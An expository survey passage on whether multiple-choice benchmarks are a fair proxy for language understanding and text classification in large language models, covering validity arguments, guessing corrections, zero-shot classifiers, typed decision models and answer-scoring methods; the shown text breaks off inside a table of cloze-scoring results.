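# Multiple-choice questions as a proxy for language understanding and text classification

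## What does it mean to use multiple choice as a proxy?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, so it can respond to written questions. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions. The model receives a question with a short list of possible answers and earns a point if it picks the one the test's makers marked as correct. People then treat the total as a measure of something broader, such as how well the model understands language or how reliably it would sort documents into categories.

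A proxy is a measurement used in place of the thing one wants to know. Multiple choice serves as a proxy for both text classification and comprehension, which are easy to confuse. A score can be good evidence of classification ability but poor evidence of comprehension.

### Two sample items

Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013), in *MCTest*, give a children's story about a turtle named James who likes making trouble. He pulls the pudding off the shelves of a grocery store and eats two jars, then orders fifteen bags of fries at a restaurant and goes home without paying. One of the four questions on the story is, in substance:

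> What did James pull off the shelves at the grocery store?
> (A) pudding (B) fries (C) food (D) splinters

Each possible answer is called an option. The correct option, pudding, is the keyed answer, and the three wrong options are distractors. The distractors also come from the story, in which James later orders fries, habitually empties food out of the freezer, and sometimes gets a splinter from sledding on the deck. Richardson and colleagues told their question writers to use words from the story in the wrong answers, because if only one option occurs in the text, a reader can pick it without understanding anything.

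The other item is a sentence from a film review, to be marked positive or negative: "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine." This is the simplest form of sentiment analysis, which is a kind of text classification, the assigning of labels from a given list. The list, called the label set, is just "positive" and "negative" here and stays the same for every review, whereas the distractors about fries and splinters belong to one question only. Partly for this reason, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) exclude classification from multiple choice in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, although a tester can give a model both items in the same form.

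Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's choice matches the answer key, so it depends on the key as well as the model. Most readers would call the Communion-wafer sentence negative, but the review site Rotten Tomatoes had marked it "fresh" because the full review gave the film three stars out of five. One dataset counted every "fresh" excerpt as positive, so a model that read the sentence as most people do would be marked wrong. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) later relabelled the same collection in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They showed each phrase on its own to three people, who rated it on a sliding scale from very negative to very positive.

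### How the format spread

Multiple choice began as a proxy for reading comprehension. Balepur and colleagues trace it to 1914, when Frederick Kelly devised the Kansas Silent Reading Test as an efficient way to measure how well pupils understood what they read. The US Army tried the format on a large scale in 1917, and researchers later worked with IBM to develop machines that replaced hand scoring.

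Richardson and colleagues chose multiple choice for MCTest because, unlike an essay, it is "objectively gradable", yet it can still test causal reasoning or basic knowledge of how the world works. They paid online workers to write 500 stories with 2,000 questions, at about $4 a story in total, and tried to rule out ways of scoring well without comprehension. The stories were fictional, so that a program could not look the answers up elsewhere, and used words that a seven-year-old would know. At least two of the four questions on each story had to require more than one sentence of the text, which made simple word matching less likely to work.

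MCTest was too small to train the neural networks of the following years. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) gathered 27,933 passages and 97,687 four-option questions from English examinations for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Teachers wrote these questions to test human readers. In a sample of 500, paid annotators judged that 59.2% required reasoning from one or more sentences rather than matching or paraphrase. The best systems of the time scored 43%, against an estimated human ceiling of 95%.

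In 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues) shifted the emphasis towards knowledge, though it kept "language understanding" in its name. The test, known as MMLU, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Most of the questions have no passage to read, and the test draws heavily on what a model has learned in training. The reason for the format was again convenience. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that free writing is notoriously hard to evaluate and has no standard metric.

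Benchmarks built from classification tasks developed alongside the multiple-choice ones. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank appeared at the same 2013 conference in Seattle as MCTest. The project's web page, *Deeply Moving*, gives an example of what the treebank's makers hoped to test: "This movie was actually neither that funny, nor super witty." A program that adds up positive and negative words gets this wrong. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) included the two-label version of the treebank, SST-2, as one of nine tasks in its General Language Understanding Evaluation. Eight of the nine were classification tasks, seven with two labels and one with three.

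One GLUE task was adapted from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test in which a reader must pick from a list the person or thing that a pronoun refers to. Wang and colleagues replaced the pronoun with each candidate and had the model judge separately whether each resulting sentence followed from the original. They warned that, because of this change in format, a model's score on the converted task would not correspond systematically to its score on the original one, even though the underlying material was the same.

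The best systems passed the human baseline on GLUE within a year. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that such benchmarks were missing important parts of language understanding, because the same models still fell well short of people overall. They responded with a harder and broader test in a similar format, and the format kept spreading. Balepur and colleagues report that multiple-choice questions make up 32% of the tasks in HELM, a large academic evaluation suite, and 79% of those in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models.

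### From a score to a claim

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how researchers commonly report a benchmark result as though it were the capability itself. If a model does well on mathematics problems, for example, they say it has mathematical reasoning. This habit leaves out construct validity, psychologists' long-standing term for the degree to which a test score reflects the ability, or "construct", that it is said to measure.

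In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick insisted that validity belongs to the meaning people give to scores, not to the test itself. He named two general threats. A test may be too narrow and omit important parts of the construct, as a reading test would if every question could be answered from a single sentence. Or scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. His examples of the second threat fit multiple choice closely: a tendency to guess, clues in an item's format, and a passage that some test takers already know. What counts as unrelated depends on what the score is claimed to measure. Outside knowledge distorts scores on MCTest, whose makers wanted answers to come from the story, but it is most of what MMLU's makers set out to measure.

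Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this outlook into a procedure, the validity argument. Whoever interprets a score first states the conclusion and the assumptions that lead to it, and then looks for evidence on each assumption. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt the procedure to machine learning and write its logic as

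M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the additional assumptions, and I for the inference. The scores alone do not yield I. If the evidence for some part of A turns out weak, the researcher has to narrow I until the remaining assumptions can carry it.

Suppose a model labels 90% of 1,800 film-review sentences correctly, and a manufacturer concludes that it understands opinions well enough to sort comments about washing machines. This conclusion first assumes that the model would do about as well on other film reviews. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this a generalization inference, and it holds if the model has not trained on the test sentences, if they are a random sample of film-review sentences, and if there are enough of them. With 1,800 sentences the sampling error is small, roughly 1.4 percentage points either way at the usual 95% level. Going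 from films to washing machines is an extrapolation, which the manufacturer can check by labelling a few hundred comments by hand. Saying that the model "understands opinions" requires a further step, a conceptualization inference from one labelling task to a general ability. Sentences like the one about the film that was neither funny nor witty help test that step, because a model that only counted positive words would label them wrongly.

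The psychometrician Denny Borsboom has defended a rival, causal account, on which a test is valid if the ability it measures causes its scores. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) relays an objection from this side that validity becomes extremely broad once it covers every interpretation and consequence of a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two accounts as complementary. The argument-based account is useful for multiple choice because it lets a researcher accept a score as evidence about classification and reject the same score as evidence about comprehension.

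### How often benchmark makers supply the argument

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often the makers of LLM benchmarks explain such reasoning. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024 and selected 445 articles that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. Twenty-nine specialists recorded what each article said it measured, the task and scoring rule it used, and the claims it made.

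Most articles (78.2%) defined the ability in question, though the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed. Even that figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since the reviewers counted articles that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Some articles compared their results with those of a similar benchmark (35.2%) or with human performance (32.4%), and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Multiple choice appeared in 40.0% of the benchmarks and was the only response format in 18.5%.

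These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded the same 46 articles with moderate agreement (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the survey omits benchmarks that companies publish outside the conferences. But an error of a few points would not change the overall finding that nearly half of new benchmarks come with no stated argument for their validity. Bean and colleagues recommend that authors justify each step, from defining the ability, through choosing the task and items, to making the final claim. They note that multiple choice is easy to score, but that models can game it and it rarely resembles real use.

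### Three senses of "fair proxy"

Whether multiple choice is a fair proxy depends on what the score is used for. A proxy is fair in level if a model that scores 80% on it would also succeed about 80% of the time at the thing of interest. It is fair in ranking if it puts models in the right order, even if the scores themselves are off. It is fair in prediction if models that score well on it also tend to succeed at a different task. The invented figures below show how a proxy can be fair in one sense but not another.

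| Model | Questions with four options | Same questions, options removed | Sorting complaints by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 74% |
| B | 80% | 55% | 81% |
| C | 70% | 40% | 69% |
| D | 60% | 25% | 78% |

The multiple-choice column can be used to tell which model answers questions best without options, since the columns with and without options both rank the models A, B, C, D. But it overstates how often a model will be right without options, by 20 points for model A and 35 for model D. It is no guide to how well the models sort complaints, because the rank correlation between the first and last columns is zero.

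A proxy that gave exactly the right level for every model would also rank the models correctly. A proxy with small errors might not, because a two-point error can reverse the order of two models that are one point apart. Whether the level or the ranking matters more depends on the decision. A buyer choosing between two models needs the ranking, while a firm deciding whether to let a model label reviews unsupervised needs the level.

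Two tests can also rank models alike without measuring the same ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Among tests of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, those of different abilities often agreed as closely as those of the same ability. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a design feature, such as the scoring format, agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a subject. Two multiple-choice tests may therefore rank models alike because they share a format, or because some models are better at nearly everything.

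Prediction is usually the most demanding use of a benchmark, because the target task can differ from the test in both content and form. Balepur and colleagues estimate from a collection of ChatGPT conversations that only 7.2% of requests are to evaluate or compare something already given. Nearly all the others require free text.

### Correcting for guesses

Part of the gap in level comes from luck. A model that picks at random among k equally likely options gets 1/k of the items right on average. This is the chance level: 50% with two options, 25% with four. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share p of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. Its accuracy is then p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives the standard correction for guessing:

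corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

The corrected score is 0 at the chance level and 1 when every answer is right. With two options, the 85.4% that Stanford NLP reported in 2013 for classifying sentences as positive or negative becomes (0.854 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.71. With four options, the 43.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, becomes (0.439 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.25. A model would need 62.6% on a two-option test to reach the same corrected score.

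The correction changes models' scores but not their ranking on the same test. Corrected scores can still be too high. In the invented table, model D's 60% falls to about 47%, still far above the 25% it scores without options. The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, but many test takers have partial knowledge. A model that ruled out two wrong options on every four-option question and guessed between the other two would score about 50%, or 33% after correction, without knowing any answer outright.

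Classification adds a complication because labels are rarely equally common. In one two-label GLUE task, the model must judge whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing, and 68% of the pairs do. A program that always answered "same" would score 68% without reading the sentences, and the formula would convert that to 0.36. For data like these, the share of the most common label is a better baseline. Wang and colleagues scored another GLUE task, on whether sentences are grammatical, with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is designed for unbalanced labels and gives uninformed guessing a score of 0.

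## Why treat sentiment analysis and text classification as multiple-choice questions?

A text classifier takes a text x and a label set Y, gives every label a probability, and outputs the label with the highest one. In symbols,

ŷ = argmax over y in Y of p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability of label y given the text, and "argmax" means the label for which that probability is largest. Answering a multiple-choice question about a passage has the same form, with a question q and a list of options O:

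ô = argmax over o in O of p(o | x, q)

The two formulas describe the same operation if the options are the labels and the question never changes. A tester can therefore turn any task with one label per text into a multiple-choice test without changing which answers are correct.

### A review and a news item

Take the film-review sentence about the Communion wafer, with the question "What is the sentiment of this review?" and the options "positive" and "negative". A model computes a raw score s for each option. A standard function, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

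p(option i) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_k))

With invented scores of 2 for "negative" and 0 for "positive", the probabilities come to 0.88 and 0.12, and the model answers "negative".

The news item is an example from *Zero-shot Text Classification With Generative Language Models* (Puri and Catanzaro, 2019). Its headline is "An Entertaining Holiday Pick", and it reports that Hastings, a multimedia retailer, has trimmed its losses and raised its forecast for the year. The question is "How is the text best described?" and the options are Science & Technology, Business, Sports and World News. Invented scores of 1, 3, −1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.11, 0.83, 0.02 and 0.04, so the predicted answer is "Business".

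A conventional classifier could return these same numbers, but it would arrive at them differently. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) point out in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* that such a classifier treats its labels as index numbers, so the word "Business" plays no part in its calculation. It has learned from many labelled examples that texts of this sort belong to, say, output number 2, and adding a "Health" label requires collecting examples of health news and training it again. A model that receives the labels in words can use what it has learned about those words elsewhere, so adding a label takes only one more line of text. This makes zero-shot classification possible, meaning classification from instructions alone, with no labelled examples of the task.

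The formal and practical arguments for the format support only the claim that a tester can present a classification task as a multiple-choice question. They do not show that a good score on an exam such as MMLU predicts good labelling, because a model that chooses exam answers well may not choose labels well.

### How the idea grew

The idea began with an attempt to turn every language task into question answering. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) wrote ten tasks, including translation, summarization and sentiment analysis, as triples of a question, a context and an answer. For film reviews the question was "Is this review negative or positive?", a wording repeated in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022). One neural network learned all ten tasks, and it could take the words of its answers from the context, the question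 or a general vocabulary. On sentiment it mostly copied from the question, which contained both labels, and it answered only "positive" or "negative".

The network learned to classify sentiment from film reviews, but it also labelled 82.1% of Amazon reviews and 80.8% of Yelp reviews correctly without further training. When McCann and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" in the question with "happy" and "angry", accuracy fell only slightly. Puri and Catanzaro considered the Amazon and Yelp reviews a weak test of adaptation, since the model had already trained on the same task with the same question and only the kind of review was new.

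Puri and Catanzaro used multiple choice explicitly in their own experiment. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-2 language model on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. For each page, the model received between 2 and 15 titles and had to write out the correct one. Half the time, "none of the above" replaced one of the titles, sometimes the correct one. They worded the question in about 25 ways. The training contained no topic or sentiment labels, but it gave the model practice at matching a text to one of several descriptions. They then tested the model on six classification datasets, with the labels as options.

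The larger of their two models, with 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), averaged 62.9% over the six datasets. That was well above the 33.1% average for random guessing, but far below the 91.9% average for a model of the same size trained on labelled examples of each task. Their model reached only 62.5% on SST-2, the film-review task with two labels. Puri and Catanzaro suspected that it could rule out unlikely labels but struggled to choose between the two most plausible ones.

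The model also occasionally gave an answer that was not on the list. For Yahoo Answers questions, it sometimes merged "Education & Reference" and "Science & Mathematics" into "Education & Mathematics". This can happen because the model writes its answer word by word rather than scoring each listed option and picking the highest.

Comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers avoids that problem but creates another. A model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", leaving too little for the word "yes" itself. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei and colleagues dealt with this by ending each classification task with the word OPTIONS and a list of the classes, which in effect made it a multiple-choice question. The paper introduced FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model with 137 billion parameters, which they made by further training a language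 model on many existing datasets rewritten as instructions. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), Sanh, Webson and colleagues reported that T0, a similar but smaller model trained on a large collection of prompts, often outperformed models many times its size on tasks it had not trained on.

### UniMC

FLAN and T0 used the list of options to help models that generate text. In *Zero-Shot Learners for Natural Language Understanding via a Unified Multiple Choice Perspective* (2022), Yang and colleagues instead described UniMC, a model that can only choose among the options. Its input consists of the options, a question if there is one, and the passage. Each option has a blank in front of it, and the model predicts whether "yes" or "no" belongs there. UniMC then applies a softmax to the "yes" scores from all the blanks and outputs the option with the highest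 result.

The options share one input but cannot influence one another inside the network, because the designers blocked the connections between them. The model averaged 78.6% across its test tasks with this block and 39.1% without it, which is barely above the 38.4% expected from guessing.

Yang and colleagues trained UniMC on existing multiple-choice datasets, with at most 20,000 examples from each task, and tested it on other kinds of task without further training. On two topic datasets it averaged 85.1%, against 15.9% for the same model without the multiple-choice training. On two sentiment datasets it averaged 93.2%, against 40.0%. UniMC has 235 million parameters and FLAN has almost 600 times as many, but UniMC nearly matched FLAN on SST-2 (91.6% against 92.6%) and slightly exceeded it on longer film reviews (94.8% against 94.1%).

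The UniMC results are good evidence that practice at choosing from changing lists of options helps a model classify text. But they concern the effect of training. They don't show whether, of two finished models, the one with the higher exam score will also label text better, which is what a buyer comparing them wants to know.

Even the multiple-choice questions turned out to be unnecessary for training. In *Zero-Shot Text Classification via Self-Supervised Tuning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed the first sentence of a paragraph and trained a model to pick it out from among the first sentences of other paragraphs. The first sentence often sums up a paragraph, so it works roughly like a label. A computer can generate millions of these training examples without human help. Their best model averaged 81.4% on ten classification tasks, compared with 78.0% for UniMC and 88.6% for models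 trained on each task's own labelled examples.

### Does the question do any work?

*Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?* (Gardner, Berant and colleagues, 2019) argues that question answering is a way of posing problems rather than a task, since "What is 2 + 3?" and "Who killed JFK?" have little in common besides being questions. To test whether the format is appropriate for a dataset, the paper proposes replacing every question with an identification number. If the task stays essentially the same, it doesn't require understanding the questions.

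Sentiment analysis fails this test completely because every item has the same question, which a single number could replace. A dataset of complex questions about pictures, such as CLEVR, passes because each question combines its parts in a new way and a system has to work out the combination.

Gardner and colleagues accepted that converting a task into questions may help a model transfer what it has learned from a closely related task. But they expected this to be rare and cited the ten-task experiment as a warning. Its published results support their view. The jointly trained network did worse on seven of the ten tasks than the same network trained on each task alone. On sentiment, it scored 86.4%, compared with 88.1% when trained on sentiment alone.

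FLAN, T0 and UniMC have since shown that transfer between tasks in a common format can work well, which weakens that part of the objection. The part about the question has more support. Yang and colleagues ran UniMC with and without a question in the input. The question made almost no difference on news topics (81.2% with it, 81.3% without) and helped slightly on SST-2 (91.6% with it, 90.2% without). On DBpedia, where the model sorts encyclopaedia entries into types such as company, artist or village, the question "What is topic of the articles?" lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 60.1%. *Zero-Shot Learners for Natural Language Understanding via a Unified Multiple Choice Perspective* reports the higher DBpedia figure as its main result. A version of GPT-3 scored 59.7%, so including the question cuts UniMC's lead from 29.2 points to 0.4.

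The same replacement test gives a different result for the options. Replacing "positive" and "negative" with 1 and 2 would not affect a conventional classifier, which already works with index numbers, but a zero-shot model couldn't tell which number meant which. When classification is posed as multiple choice, most of the instruction is therefore in the labels. A good score is evidence that the model can connect texts with label words, but not that it understands questions, since the question is the same for every text.

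### Typed decision models

In September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI began selling Jev, a model that treats text classification as answering multiple-choice questions. Jev takes a text, a question and options written by the caller, and returns a probability for each option instead of generating text. Researchers now call such systems typed decision models, because the caller fixes the type of answer in advance. The company's founder announced Jev in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), borrowing "System One" from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking.

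The input consists of a "state" and questions. The state is the material to judge, which can be plain text or a structured record such as a customer's file. The questions come in three types. Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that the name "Noul" is short for Bernoulli, the probability distribution for yes/no outcomes. The examples below are invented and concern this comment on a washing machine: "Wonderfully quiet, but the door leaked after a week."

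| Type | What the caller supplies | What comes back | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Up to 255 named options, each with a description | A probability for each option, and a confidence | Which part does the complaint concern: drum, door, electronics or hose? |
| Score | Between 2 and 10 ordered levels, each with a description | A position on the scale, and a confidence | How satisfied is the customer, from 1 to 5? |
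| Noul | A statement or yes/no question | The probability of "yes" | Did the machine leak? |

Jev can answer many questions about the same state in one request. It answers them in parallel, and no answer affects another. Almeida reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens (pieces of words), with no charge for output.

He also writes that Jev "can't hallucinate", which is true only in the sense that every answer comes from the caller's list. Jev could never return "Education & Mathematics", but it can still choose the wrong option. Willison, who recommends such models for anything one can express as classification, adds that Jev doesn't explain its choices. If it marks a message as spam, the user cannot ask which words led to that decision.

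Competitors followed within weeks. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested Jev alongside Cloudflare's Clef, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Microsoft-Decision-1. Clef, whose weights anyone can download, accepts requests written for Jev unchanged, and the other two have question types that correspond to Jev's. Independent developers have also built small versions, including Kev, Laya, Von and Verdict, which Ibrahim and Zaki list in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026). Some of these use encoders from the same broad family as UniMC's.

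*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) traces each component of this approach to earlier work. Researchers had already turned classification into filling a blank with one of a few label words, and GPT-3's developers had popularized choosing the answer to which a model assigns the highest probability. Other programs could already force a model's output into a permitted form, and small encoders could already accept new labels at the time of use. Passing uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model goes back at least to work on "reject options" in 1970. By this account, typed decision models mainly add the combination of options declared with each request, a guaranteed form of output, many questions per text, and probabilities that other software can act on directly.

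Tang and Zheng also audited 28 papers that appeared between 19 and 24 September 2026 to see whether the special interface makes answers more accurate than reading the label probabilities of an ordinary language model. Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 21 made no such comparison and one was unclear. The other five found no clear advantage for the interface itself. In one, a model with a dedicated decision component and an otherwise matched model with ordinary label probabilities both averaged 76.1%. Another tested models on screening phone calls for scams, using a scale where 1 means perfect separation of scams from honest calls. The typed models scored 0.974 and the ordinary readout scored 0.950, but the difference was not statistically significant.

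These comparisons come from only five early papers, and all of them involve other systems because Jev's internal design is secret. Still, the results fit the formula at the start of this section. If both methods choose the most probable option from the same list, most of the difference in accuracy should come from how good the probabilities are, which depends on the model and its training. On published tasks, without any training on the task, Jev matched or beat the original researchers' method on 12 of the 46 test sets that Šuppa and Kopčan tried.

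### Where the equivalence is incomplete

Hong, Park and colleagues (*Empowering Sentence Encoders with Prompting and Label Retrieval for Zero-shot Text Classification*, 2022) distinguish classification from exams by its fixed label set. They tested the same methods on six classification datasets and six multiple-choice datasets, including RACE. Their method used a sentence encoder to convert each text and label into a list of numbers, then picked the label closest to the text. They compared it with GPT-2 and GPT-3, using a correction for options that are probable regardless of the question.

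| Method | Parameters | Classification, average | Multiple choice, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, corrected | 774 million | 70.3% | 41.4% |
| GPT-3, corrected | 175 billion | 70.4% | 55.5% |
| Sentence encoder | 335 million | 78.9% | 43.9% |

Larger GPT models scored 14 points higher on multiple choice but hardly any higher on classification. The small encoder scored 8.5 points higher than GPT-3 on classification but 11.6 points lower on multiple choice. Hong and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had memorized much of the specific knowledge that exam questions require. Results from three older systems can't establish how today's models would rank, but they show that a ranking from one kind of test can reverse on the other, even when every method chooses from a list.

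Using the same labels for every text also means that one misunderstanding can cause many errors. A model that misreads one distractor in an exam may lose one point, while a model that misreads the label "World News" can go wrong on every text to which that label applies. But a repeated mistake is easier to correct. If someone notices that the model chooses "World News" too often, they can lower that label's score for every text. This correction is impossible when each option appears only once.

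A label's name also may not reveal its definition. Yin and colleagues worked with messages about emergencies, in which "shelter" means that people need shelter. When they replaced the label's name with its dictionary definition, the model had to judge whether the people there needed "a structure that provides privacy and protection from danger", which is close enough to work. Other labels follow an annotation convention, a rule that the annotators followed but that the name does not state. In one dataset of hateful posts, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev took the label literally and chose it for 85 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150.

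Šuppa and Kopčan named unstated conventions as the main cause on 18 of the 34 test sets where Jev fell short of the original method. This diagnosis involved judgment, because a language model proposed the causes and one of the researchers checked them. In a more direct test, adding the conventions to the questions raised scores by 2.5 points on average, which confirms that missing conventions matter. But rewriting the questions more thoroughly, with the help of labelled examples, raised scores by 14.4 points, so stating the conventions gives only a small part of the improvement possible with labelled examples. Adding a definition may also fail because models sometimes follow an option's name rather than its description.

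The argmax formula also works poorly when several labels apply. "We have no clean water and my brother has broken his leg" needs both "water supply" and "medical assistance". The emergency dataset has eleven labels for needs, plus "none" for messages that report no need. If a model can choose any combination of the eleven, there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible answers. An ordinary multiple-choice question allows only one label, and the softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1, so two labels that both clearly apply might get only 0.5 each.

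Yin and colleagues avoid this by having a model judge each label separately. They write a sentence for each label, such as "The people there need shelter", and the model decides whether it follows from the text. Any number of these sentences can be true, including none. The Noul questions of typed decision models work the same way. This solves the problem, but it replaces one multiple-choice question with eleven yes/no questions, and someone has to decide how high a probability counts as "yes".

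Argmax is a problem for ordered labels because it ignores their order. Suppose a model rates a review on five levels, from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The most probable level is 1, but the average is 2.4, and the answer that would be the fewest levels off on average is 2. Plain accuracy also ignores the order, since it treats "positive" and "very negative" as equally wrong for a very positive review.

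More levels also make sentiment harder to judge. When Liu and colleagues reran UniMC, it scored 90.1% on the two-label film reviews and 45.6% on a five-level version. A model trained on labelled examples also dropped, from 95.9% to 59.9%, so the format is not the only reason. Jev's Score type does take account of order, but the choice of type can also affect the result. Tang and Zheng cite a study of Jev as a grader in which switching from Choice to Score changed accuracy by up to 10.5 points.

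Finally, uneven label frequencies affect individual answers as well as the baseline for guessing. The options on a list give no hint of these frequencies, yet the correct probability depends on them. Suppose that one customer message in ten is a complaint, and that a certain wording is three times as likely in a complaint as in any other message. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a message with this wording is a complaint is

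(0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.25

A model that treated both labels as equally common would put the probability of a complaint at 0.75 and label the message a complaint. It may have fully understood the wording, but it lacks information about how common complaints are in the mailbox, which a few hundred labelled messages would provide.

### The argument as premises

With these limits in view, the case for multiple choice as a proxy for classification rests on five premises:

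1. Each text has exactly one correct label, and that label is among the options. Annotators can test this by counting the texts to which several labels apply, or none.
2. The options, together with any definitions shown, state the rule that the annotators followed. If they do not, adding the missing rules should raise the score.
3. The model's choice depends on what the options mean, so it stays the same when a tester reorders them or rewords them without changing their meaning.
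4. The choice also depends on the text. Without the text, the model should do no better than someone who knows only how common each label is.
5. The test resembles the intended job in the length of its label list and in how often each label occurs.

If all five hold, a model's accuracy on a classification task in multiple-choice form is a fair estimate of how well it would label similar texts. Two broader conclusions each need a further premise:

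6. To judge classification ability from a general exam such as MMLU, one must also assume that models which choose better from changing options choose better from a fixed label set. The reversal that Hong and colleagues found counts against this.
7. To conclude that a model understands what it reads, one must also assume that it could not choose the right labels so often without understanding the texts. The formal equivalence offers no support for this, since it holds for a program that only counts words as much as for a careful reader.

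## How is a model's choice read, and what besides meaning changes it?

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the tester's software turns those probabilities into a choice. Testers do this in three main ways, which can give different answers for the same model on the same item. Some apparent misunderstandings therefore come from the method of reading the choice. Others come from the model, which may favour an option because of its letter, its position in the list or its name.

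### Letter, cloze and text scoring

Letter scoring starts from a prompt that contains the question, the lettered options and a cue such as "Answer:". The software looks up the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on as the next token and takes the largest. It usually also rescales them so that they add up to 1:

rescaled p(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B) + …)

Cloze scoring leaves the options out of the prompt. The software attaches each option's text to the question in turn and computes how probable the model finds that continuation. If x is the prompt and option y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, its probability is a product with one factor per token:

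P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of an option y given a question x, P(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of the option's n tokens. None of these exceeds 1, so long options tend to have smaller products than short ones. Length normalisation corrects for this by comparing the average log probability per token, (1/n) log P(y | x). Another correction divides P(y | x) by the option's prior probability, measured after a stock phrase that leaves out the question. The ratio measures how much more likely the question makes the option.

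In text scoring, the model reads the options and writes an answer in its own words. A person, a pattern-matching script or a second model then identifies which option the answer refers to.

Suppose a tester gives a model the film-review sentence about the Communion wafer, with the options (A) "good" and (B) "a disappointment". For cloze scoring, the tester ends the review with "Overall, the film is". An option's prior is its probability after that phrase alone, without the review. With the invented probabilities below, the methods give different answers.

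| Method | "good" | "a disappointment" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | 0.03 | 0.02 | good |
| Cloze scoring, raw | 0.04 | 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 | good |
| Cloze scoring, length-normalised | ln 0.04 = −3.2 | ½ ln 0.02 = −2.0 | a disappointment |
| Cloze scoring, divided by prior | 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.5 | 0.02 / 0.004 = 5 | a disappointment |
| Text scoring | | "The reviewer found it empty, so B." | a disappointment |

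Letter scoring goes wrong because the two letters have only 5% of the probability between them. Most of the rest is on "The", the word that would begin the model's written answer. After rescaling, the letters have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, which look like an ordinary close decision. Raw cloze scoring goes wrong because "good" is a common way to finish the sentence regardless of the review. The review halved the probability of "good" and made "a disappointment" five times as likely.

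### Why the methods disagree

Letter scoring only works if a model can connect a letter with the option next to it, and weak models often can't. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, recall an experiment by Robinson and Wingate in which GPT-3 gave "A" the highest probability under both orderings of the same list. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, found the same bias in many small open models. They asked 26 models whether each of 885 statements was true, with "Yes" as option A and "No" as option B. Only 149 of the statements were true, but 13 models wrote "A" nearly every time. When Khatun and Brown shuffled the options, 11 of those 13 kept answering "A" whatever it stood for, so their scores give almost no information about what they know.

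Cloze scoring avoids option letters but suffers from surface-form competition, which Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described in *Surface Form Competition*. One example question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The keyed answer is "Whirlpool bath", and the distractors include "Puddle" and "Coffee cup". Even a model that can identify the right answer may give much more probability to "Bathtub", which has a similar meaning but isn't an option. As with the many ways of saying "yes" in the FLAN experiments, this leaves less probability for "Whirlpool bath", so a distractor with fewer synonyms can score higher.

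Dividing by the prior is their remedy. They compared it with the other forms of cloze scoring on 16 test sets, and for the largest GPT-3 model it gave the best or joint best result on 62.5% of them. Some of that model's results show how much depends on the formula:

| Test | Raw | Length-normalised | Divided by prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (OpenBookQA) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
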